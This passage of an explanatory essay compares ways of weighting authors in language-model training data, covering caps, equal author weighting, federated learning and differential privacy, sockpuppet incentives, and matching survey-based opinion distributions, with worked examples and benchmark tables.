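| Token weighting | $1$ | 23% | 90% | 12.3 | 900,000 |
| Power rule with $a = 0.5$ | $n^{-0.5}$ | 35% | 50% | 36 | 324,000 |
| Cap at 10,000 tokens | $\min(1, 10{,}000/n)$ | 34% | 53% | 33 | 353,000 |
| Equal author weighting | $1/n$ | 47% | 10% | 100 | 111,000 |

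In the invented community of 100 writers, setting $a = 0.5$ makes a prolific writer count 9 times as much as an occasional one, since 9 is the square root of 81. View A then gets $45 + 2 \times 9 = 63$ out of a total weight of $90 + 10 \times 9 = 180$, or 35%. The ten prolific writers have exactly half the weight, the most that Mill's limit allows. The formula for repeated statements also gives a ratio of 9 when the correlation is 0.1. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that a developer might choose $a$ by measuring how much new information authors add when they return to a subject.

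The last column applies the formula for the effective number of authors to individual tokens. Unequal factors make training noisier because the result depends more on a small part of the text. Full equality raises the effective number of authors to 100, but the 900,000 tokens then count as only 111,000. The power rule and the cap keep more than a third of the effective tokens and about triple the effective number of authors. The calculation exaggerates the loss because it treats tokens as independent, while a heavy writer's tokens partly repeat one another.

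### Federated learning as a precedent

Some developers of federated learning systems have already had to decide how much each person should count. In federated learning, many people's devices train a shared model without sending their text to a central server. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016, and phone keyboards use it to improve next-word suggestions. In each round, each phone in a sample computes how the model should change to fit the text on that phone, and a server averages the changes. Google's original method weighted each phone by its number of training examples, which is close to token weighting. A server can instead count every phone equally, which is close to equal author weighting.

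Federated learning adopted caps to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. The user-level version covers everything a person contributed, so developers must limit how much any one person can affect the model. When Google researchers added this guarantee to federated training in 2017, they used the cap rule in the table, weighting each user in proportion to their number of examples up to a maximum.

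*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a way to cap each user's contribution to text collected in one place. The method keeps at most $b$ examples per user, then converts a privacy guarantee for single examples into one for users. In the simplest form of the guarantee, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $b$ examples can change it by a factor of at most $e^{b\varepsilon}$. The guide suggests setting $b$ to the median number of examples per user and adjusting it if necessary.

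Capping each author's contribution at the median can have the same effect as weighting authors equally. In the invented community, the median author wrote 1,000 tokens, and a cap at that level gives all 100 authors the same weight. In the Reddit sample from early 2026, about 63% of authors contributed only once, so the median is one post or comment. That cap would leave each author with one item and discard 57% of the posts and comments.

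The choice of cap trades bias against variance, according to a 2019 paper cited in *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025). A low cap biases the result by dropping data from heavy users, while a high cap requires more random noise to hide any one person's effect. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) suggests that researchers should measure the data budget in people rather than text when the privacy guarantee covers users. That assumes each person can supply as much text as training needs.

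These methods show that a developer can train a language model while limiting each person's weight. However, their purpose is privacy rather than fair representation, and phones provide a reliable link between text and its author, which web text usually lacks.

### The costs of equality

Under equal author weighting, a token from an occasional writer in the invented community counts 81 times as much as one from a prolific writer. A joke, typo or line of spam from someone who posted once therefore has the same total effect as a careful blogger's whole archive. Quality filters remove some of this text, but they make mistakes, and a large weight magnifies each one.

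Large factors also encourage memorisation. Multiplying a token's loss by 81 is roughly like training on it 81 times, and models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Olmo 3's developers repeated no source more than about seven times when they chose their mixture. A model that has memorised a passage may reproduce it word for word, so giving authors equal votes would put the privacy of those who wrote least at the greatest risk. A cap avoids this because its factor never exceeds 1, provided the developer doesn't make up for the lost text with extra passes.

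Equal weighting also requires a developer to know who wrote each passage before training begins, which is harder still. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that Common Crawl chose not to require attribution for the text it collects. It describes a related task, linking a model's answers to the text behind them, as largely unsolved. Solving that task would not necessarily identify authors. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier), for example, uses 3,537 made-up articles in the style of Wikipedia to test whether a method can find the document behind an answer, but not whether it can identify who wrote the document.

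Wührl and colleagues also describe a way to train separate parts of a model on datasets from known owners, so that a developer can estimate how much each dataset contributed to an answer. This could work for newspapers and publishers, but a forum's posts would still be grouped under one owner, even if some users wrote more than others.

A developer would have to decide how to count text that has no known author. Leaving it out would deny a vote to everyone who wrote it. Counting each page as a separate author would favour people who publish many short pages. Counting each site as one author would give Wikipedia the same weight as a personal blog. Each choice could change the balance of opinion as much as the inequality the developer set out to correct.

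Developers must also choose how to count pages with several known authors. Suppose 40 people each write 250 tokens of a 10,000-token Wikipedia article and nothing else. Each of them gets a fortieth of a vote if the article counts as one author, and a full vote if they count separately, which gives the article 40 votes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a method that looks for the largest set of examples in which each user is associated with at most $b$ of them. Under a similar rule, a shared page could count towards the limit of each of its authors. But if one of them had already reached the limit, the developer might have to drop the page, including what the other 39 wrote.

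Text that people write with chatbots has no obvious author. Wührl and colleagues report that generated texts now outnumber human-written ones. Counting the model as the author gives a single vote to everything it helped people write, while counting each user as an author lets the model's wording habits influence thousands of votes.

Even if a developer solved all these problems, people who write nothing would still have no vote, and view A would get 47%, compared with 58.7% in the whole invented community.

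### More words or more names

A few people already write partly to influence models. Gwern Branwen, who compares writing to voting, says in *You Should Write More Online* that he would pay to get his website into training text. Tyler Cowen shared Branwen's case for writing online in a Marginal Revolution post, *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). Card reports in *Why Write?* that Cowen has been posting short accounts of periods in his life so that AI can write better biographies of him. The blogger Sean Goedecke says he wrote so much in one year partly to establish an early presence in the training data.

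People who want to spread a view have more reason to write about it than people who casually hold the opposite view. Under token weighting, their extra writing can create the correlation between volume and opinion that distorts a pool. In the invented community, a supporter of view A could raise its share from 23% to 50% by adding 486 statements, or 486,000 tokens at the usual rate of one statement per 1,000 tokens. Writing that much would take a person months, but a language model could do it very quickly.

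Scott Alexander describes the same weakness in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, where he considers what would happen if a model averaged all the religious opinions in its corpus. A good essay for atheism would barely change the average, and a few people who published thousands of related novels would have far more influence. He thinks the question may not arise for religion, because he expects developers to train models to be neutral on it.

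Writers have a better chance of influencing a model on neglected subjects. In *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, Gwern advises people to avoid politics and current news, which others already cover heavily. He guesses that his own essay makes up a nontrivial percentage of everything online about its exact topic. This advice makes sense under token weighting, because an author's weight depends on their share of the text on a question. Gwern also advises writers to keep their pages easy for crawlers to copy, and suspects that length may help. He considers long quotations risky because deduplication might remove the whole essay.

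If everyone used one name, equal author weighting would make most of this extra writing useless, because a person who published 5,000 novels would still have one vote. But people can use several names, and each name would get a vote. If one of the invented community's 100 authors posed as ten, that person would have 10 of 109 votes, or 9% instead of 1%. Just six false accounts with one short comment each could raise view A from 47% to 50%.

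The intermediate rules have a milder version of the same weakness. Under the power rule, an author who divides $n$ tokens equally among $k$ accounts gets a total weight of

$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^a = k^{1-a}\, n^a$$

With $a = 0.5$, a person who splits their text evenly over ten accounts multiplies their weight by about 3.2. Under a cap of 10,000 tokens, a writer with 81,000 tokens could recover their full weight by spreading the text over nine accounts.

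No choice of formula can remove this problem if the weight depends only on how much each account has written. Let $f(n)$ be the weight of an account with $n$ tokens. Splitting 81,000 tokens into 81 accounts of 1,000 must not pay, so

$$f(81{,}000) \ge 81\, f(1{,}000)$$

The prolific writer must therefore keep at least 81 times the occasional writer's weight. Any rule that lowers the ratio gives the prolific writer a reason to open more accounts, and a developer can prevent that only by finding out which accounts belong to the same person.

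Separate accounts are harder to police because they aren't always a sign of bad faith. Many people use different names for their hobbies and their politics. In the earlier example, Ana's million tokens, mostly about baking, used up nearly all of her equal vote and left "yes" with less than 0.1%. If she had posted her nine comments about traffic from a separate account, they would have had a full vote and "yes" would have got 50%.

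A developer could try to link accounts by writing style. Gwern warns that public writing exposes people to being identified this way, and reports that models can already recognise his anonymous comments. But linking accounts would remove the privacy that makes some people willing to write. Software can also easily give each false account a different style. Requiring proof of identity would be more reliable for new text, but it would not help with the decades of posts already in corpora.

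Software makes both kinds of manipulation easier. Weighting authors equally would cut the AI agents' share of the combined Reddit and Moltbook samples from 28% to 6%, but their owners could raise it again by registering more agents.

Alexander also asks whether a whole writing career is the best way to vote on moral questions, when a short list of moral opinions might do. Collecting such lists would still require checks for duplicate voters, but people would not have to publish anything, so the nurse on night shifts could submit one too.

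## Matching the opinions of a population

Opinion surveys already collect short statements of people's views, including those of people who never publish anything. A developer could therefore leave the authors' weights alone and adjust the model's answers until they are spread as a population's answers are. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this aim distributional pluralism. If every member of a population $G$ counts equally, the target is

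$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} p_i(y \mid x)$$

where $p_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that person $i$ would give answer $y$ to question $x$. This is another linear pool, with equal weights for people instead of weights based on how much they wrote. As a voting rule, it is again a random dictatorship, but with every person equally likely to be drawn.

Sorensen and colleagues also define Overton pluralism, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, in which it faithfully adopts a perspective someone specifies. Asked whether to close the town centre to cars, an Overton-pluralistic model would set out both sides, and a steerably pluralistic one would argue Ben's side on request. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer "yes" as often as the residents would.

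An ideal base model sampled at temperature 1 already meets this definition if the "population" consists of the statements in its corpus. In the invented community, 23% of the statements favour view A, and so do 23% of the model's answers. But 58.7% of the people hold view A. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.23 - 0.587| + |0.77 - 0.413|\big) = 0.357$$

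With equal author weighting, the distance would be 0.117.

Sorensen and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training may help a base model match the population of internet users. That works only if users state their views equally often. They mention overfitting and textual clues as complications, but not that some users write more than others. They also suggest training on more text from the target population, but ten times as much text from the same 100 writers would still give view A 23%, because the other 900 people write nothing. A survey of 100 randomly chosen residents would typically come within about 5 points of the true figure.

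### Measuring the distance

Total variation treats all wrong answers alike, which is a problem when survey answers have an order. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models have a total variation distance of 1 from the public, though the first model's answer is much closer to the public's.

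They use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one step along the answer scale costs 1. With $N$ ordered answers, the largest possible cost is $N - 1$, so they score a model by averaging

$$1 - \frac{\text{Wasserstein distance}}{N - 1}$$

over the questions. If the scale has four steps, the model that answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 on that question and the other scores 0.

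A third measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each distribution with the midpoint between them:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even if one distribution gives an answer zero probability. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With natural logarithms, the divergence between the invented community and the model trained on its text is 0.068, and the distance is 0.26.

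All these measures can give a good score to a model that has learned nothing about a population. In the invented community, a model that answered at random, with even odds, would have a total variation distance of 0.087, which is better than either token weighting or equal author weighting. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered answers, choosing at random gets a Wasserstein score of 0.83, higher than the 0.67 for always giving the most popular answer.

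In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked an Olmo model, without naming a country, to state how answers to the World Values Survey would be distributed, and compared the result with 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the percentages the model gave. A benchmark should therefore also report the score that an even split of answers would get.

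### How close models are

Santurkar and colleagues built the first widely used benchmark of this kind, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions in 15 American polls by Pew Research Center. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by measuring the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. The opinions of each of the 60 demographic groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were.

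The base models gave answers closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. But the scores also depended on how spread out the answers were. text-davinci-003, an older post-trained model, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single answer and scored between 0.66 and 0.72 with groups defined by ideology or income. The small base model ada scored between 0.79 and 0.83 with the same groups. These ranges are close to the 0.67 and 0.83 in the four-answer example, so ada's higher scores may reflect evenly spread answers more than knowledge of Americans' views.

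Later comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions isolate the effect of post-training, which Chawla and colleagues could not do. Sorensen and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between models and American respondents on questions from international surveys. The distance was 0.36 to 0.43 for the base models and 0.41 to 0.56 for the post-trained versions. They put the distance between the United States and Japan at 0.26, so even the base models were further from Americans than the Japanese were.

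How closely a model matches a population also depends on how researchers ask for its answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were far from the stated bias, but the models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or gave the percentages. On survey and book-preference questions, GPT-4's average total variation distance from the target groups was 0.550 using answer-letter probabilities, 0.278 using 30 written answers and 0.229 using stated percentages, compared with 0.363 for an even split across the answers.

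*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether post-training affects these two abilities differently. It used 59 Pew questions about the economy, first for the whole public and then for six groups, including Republicans and Protestants. In one test, each model repeatedly answered in free text as a survey participant, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the other test, each model directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer. The table gives average total variation distances, where lower is better.

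| Model | Sampled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Post-training made the sampled answers much worse in all three pairs, even though the researchers raised the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5 to get more varied answers. Post-training improved the stated percentages in two pairs. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

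The base models' results are good only by comparison, since on total variation they beat an even split in just 11 of 21 cases. On the Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, because their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers. These results don't show how much of the remaining error comes from who writes online. Measuring that would require counting the views in the training text on the same questions, as Xu and colleagues did for Supreme Court cases.

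### Reweighting people and describing them

Pollsters have long had to estimate a population's views from an unrepresentative sample. They divide people into groups, estimate each group's answers, and combine the estimates using the groups' real sizes:

$$\hat P(y) = \sum_g \pi_g\, \hat p(y \mid g)$$

Here $\pi_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, usually taken from a census. The standard version, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), estimates a small group's opinions partly from those of similar groups, much as Kapatsinski's transformer drew on similar contexts for rare ones.

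Suppose 80 of the invented community's 100 authors are under 50 and 40% of them hold view A, compared with 75% of the 20 older authors. That gives the usual 47%. If a census shows that half the residents are over 50, the reweighted figure is

$$0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 75\% = 57.5\%$$

which is close to the true 58.7%. The correction works because silent people in this example hold roughly the same views as writers of their own age. If age had no connection with the views of writers, the result would stay at 47%. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) notes that MRP relies on such an assumption, that within each group the people in the sample don't differ from the rest in their answers, and that the assumption can't be tested. Web text makes it especially doubtful, because strong opinions are one reason people write.

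Reweighting also requires knowing which group each author belongs to. *PoSSUM* (2025) uses language models to survey social-media users, then weights the results to match a population table based on the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The table also includes past votes, taken from another survey, because weighting by age and education alone may leave political differences uncorrected.

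A developer can use the same formula without identifying any authors by prompting a model to answer as a member of each group. The group shares come from the census, but the answers within each group still come from a model trained on token-weighted text. If the most prolific writers under 50 differ from other people under 50, asking for "a typical resident under 50" doesn't correct the difference. Santurkar and colleagues found that such prompts usually improved the match with a group, but only modestly, and eliminated none of the disparities in how well models matched different groups. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that the match between simulated answers and individual respondents also varies strongly with the method used to generate the answers.

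Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared simulated respondents with pollsters' own methods, using a Korean survey of media habits such as watching YouTube. With 100 real respondents, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) was as accurate as simple group averages from about 400. In Kim's preregistered tests, adding simulated respondents gave no reliable advantage over MRP. The simulated respondents were based on personas aged 19 or older, so the simulated "teens" were all 19, while the survey's teenagers were 10 to 19.

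The simulated answers were still useful as an additional input to the MRP model. In a later test outside the registered plan, Kim found that adding them improved estimates for groups that the real sample had missed, at every sample size with one language model and at the smallest sizes with another. The questions were about habits, so the results may not carry over to opinions.

### Training on survey answers

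Developers can also train a model on people's answers to surveys. The loss can be the same as in pretraining, but each respondent supplies one answer to each question. The fitted probabilities therefore approach the share of respondents who gave each answer, or the weighted share if the developer uses the survey's weights. How much a respondent has written online does not affect the weight of their answer.

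Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea in *Spectrum Tuning*. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, people's ratings, collections of poems and random draws from known distributions. Each training example describes a task and then lists several inputs and outputs in random order, and the loss covers only the outputs. The model sees each example only once, to limit memorisation.

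Three base models were trained and then tested on seven datasets from sources not used in training. Results on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international surveys, were typical. The figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences from people's answers.

| Model family | Base model | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
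| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across all 21 combinations of model and dataset, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. It also made the models much better at following the answer format, raising the probability they put on valid answers from about half to over 90%. Training on the full set gave an average divergence of 0.069, but training on a tenth as many examples gave 0.086, no better than the base models' 0.083.

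The gains over base models are therefore modest, but they carry over to new surveys. There is less evidence that they carry over to the kinds of questions that don't appear in surveys. The questions in all seven test datasets have a short list of possible answers, whereas a user might ask for advice on a letter to the council about parking. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether results from multiple-choice questions apply to free text.

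Other researchers have trained models directly on survey distributions. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model to reproduce the differences between groups' answers, then uses those differences to estimate one group's answers from the other groups' answers. This may help with groups a survey missed, if the differences stay similar across questions.

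A model may also do well on a survey that is supposed to be new to it because its training data included the results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tests GPT-4o mini on an American election survey from 2022. The model's training data extends to October 2023, seven months after the survey's release, and could include summaries of the answers.

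### Objections to matching a population

Someone has to choose the population. In the town of Ana and Ben, one of the ten residents supports closing the centre to cars. If ten people who cycle in from a neighbouring village also count, and all of them support the closure, the share rises to 11 in 20. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, and offer no single answer. Every rule has this problem, though. A pretrained model also reflects some mixture of people, which nobody chose and few can describe. If developers name the population, critics can at least dispute that choice.

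On questions of fact, matching a population would be harmful. If a fifth of people believed a false claim about a vaccine, the model would repeat it in a fifth of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. A developer could then match opinion only among those. But the developer would have to decide what counts as reasonable, and that decision could affect the result more than the survey does.

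A single user also sees one answer instead of a distribution, and can't tell that chance picked it. A model could instead reply that about 59% of residents hold view A. Post-trained models are fairly good at such estimates, but a correct estimate is weak evidence of how the same model answers when asked for one opinion. When Liu and colleagues asked models to predict a particular group's opinions, the answer a model gave the highest percentage differed from its own most likely answer on 37% of questions.

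Another way to inform a single user is to set out every reasonable view, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training even a small model to do this. But giving equal space to a view held by 2% of people and one held by 98% can create a false balance. Including the percentages would reduce that risk.

Surveys also have gaps. None of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions is about the town centre, and all come from polls of Americans. People may refuse to take part, or give the answer they think is respectable. These errors can be serious, but survey organisers can invite people who never write online and compare the respondents with a census, neither of which is possible with a corpus.

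A more fundamental objection is that models should serve individuals. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on combined preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist. In her example, 60% of annotators prefer direct responses and 40% prefer caveats. Training on the average favours direct responses and poorly serves users who prefer caveats.

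Matching the population would serve these users even less well. If the model gave direct responses 60% of the time, regardless of who asked, the chance of a user getting the style they prefer would be

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$$

A model that was always direct would suit 60% of users, while one that learned each person's preference could suit nearly all of them. Personalisation would also let people who publish nothing influence the answers they receive by stating their preferences in conversation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism.

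The argument is convincing for style, length and level of detail, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else, but weaker for collective decisions. If a model tells Ana that the centre should close and tells Ben that it shouldn't, each hears only what they already thought. Gârbacea recognises the danger of filter bubbles, in which people rarely meet opposing views, and of models that use what they know about a person to manipulate them. She would personalise style freely, allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards, and keep factual accuracy the same for everyone. Those limits don't settle what a model should say by default when someone asks about a matter a whole town has to decide.

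### The four rules compared

Distributional pluralism determines how a model's answers should be spread, but it needs another rule to determine whom to count. In the invented community, the model could match the spread of opinions across the statements, the authors or all the residents.

| | Token weighting | Equal author weighting | One person, one vote | Distributional pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
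| Who counts | Authors, in proportion to how much they write | Every author equally | Every member of a population equally | Whoever the developer includes in the target |
| People who write nothing | No influence | No influence | The same influence as everyone else | Equal influence if the target is a representative survey, none if it is a corpus |
| Writing more | Increases an author's influence | Doesn't increase an author's total influence | Has no effect | Has no effect on a survey target, but can change one based on text |
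| Using false names | Gains nothing unless the person also writes more | Adds a vote for each name | Gains little if organisers check identities or sample from a reliable list | Depends on how the developer collected the target |
| Data needed | Text | Text linked to its authors | Answers from the whole population or a representative sample | A target distribution for each question, or a way to predict one |
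| Range of topics | Anything people write about | The same, with less accuracy where a few prolific authors wrote most of the text | Questions that someone has put to the population | Questions with a known target, and others only as far as the model generalises |
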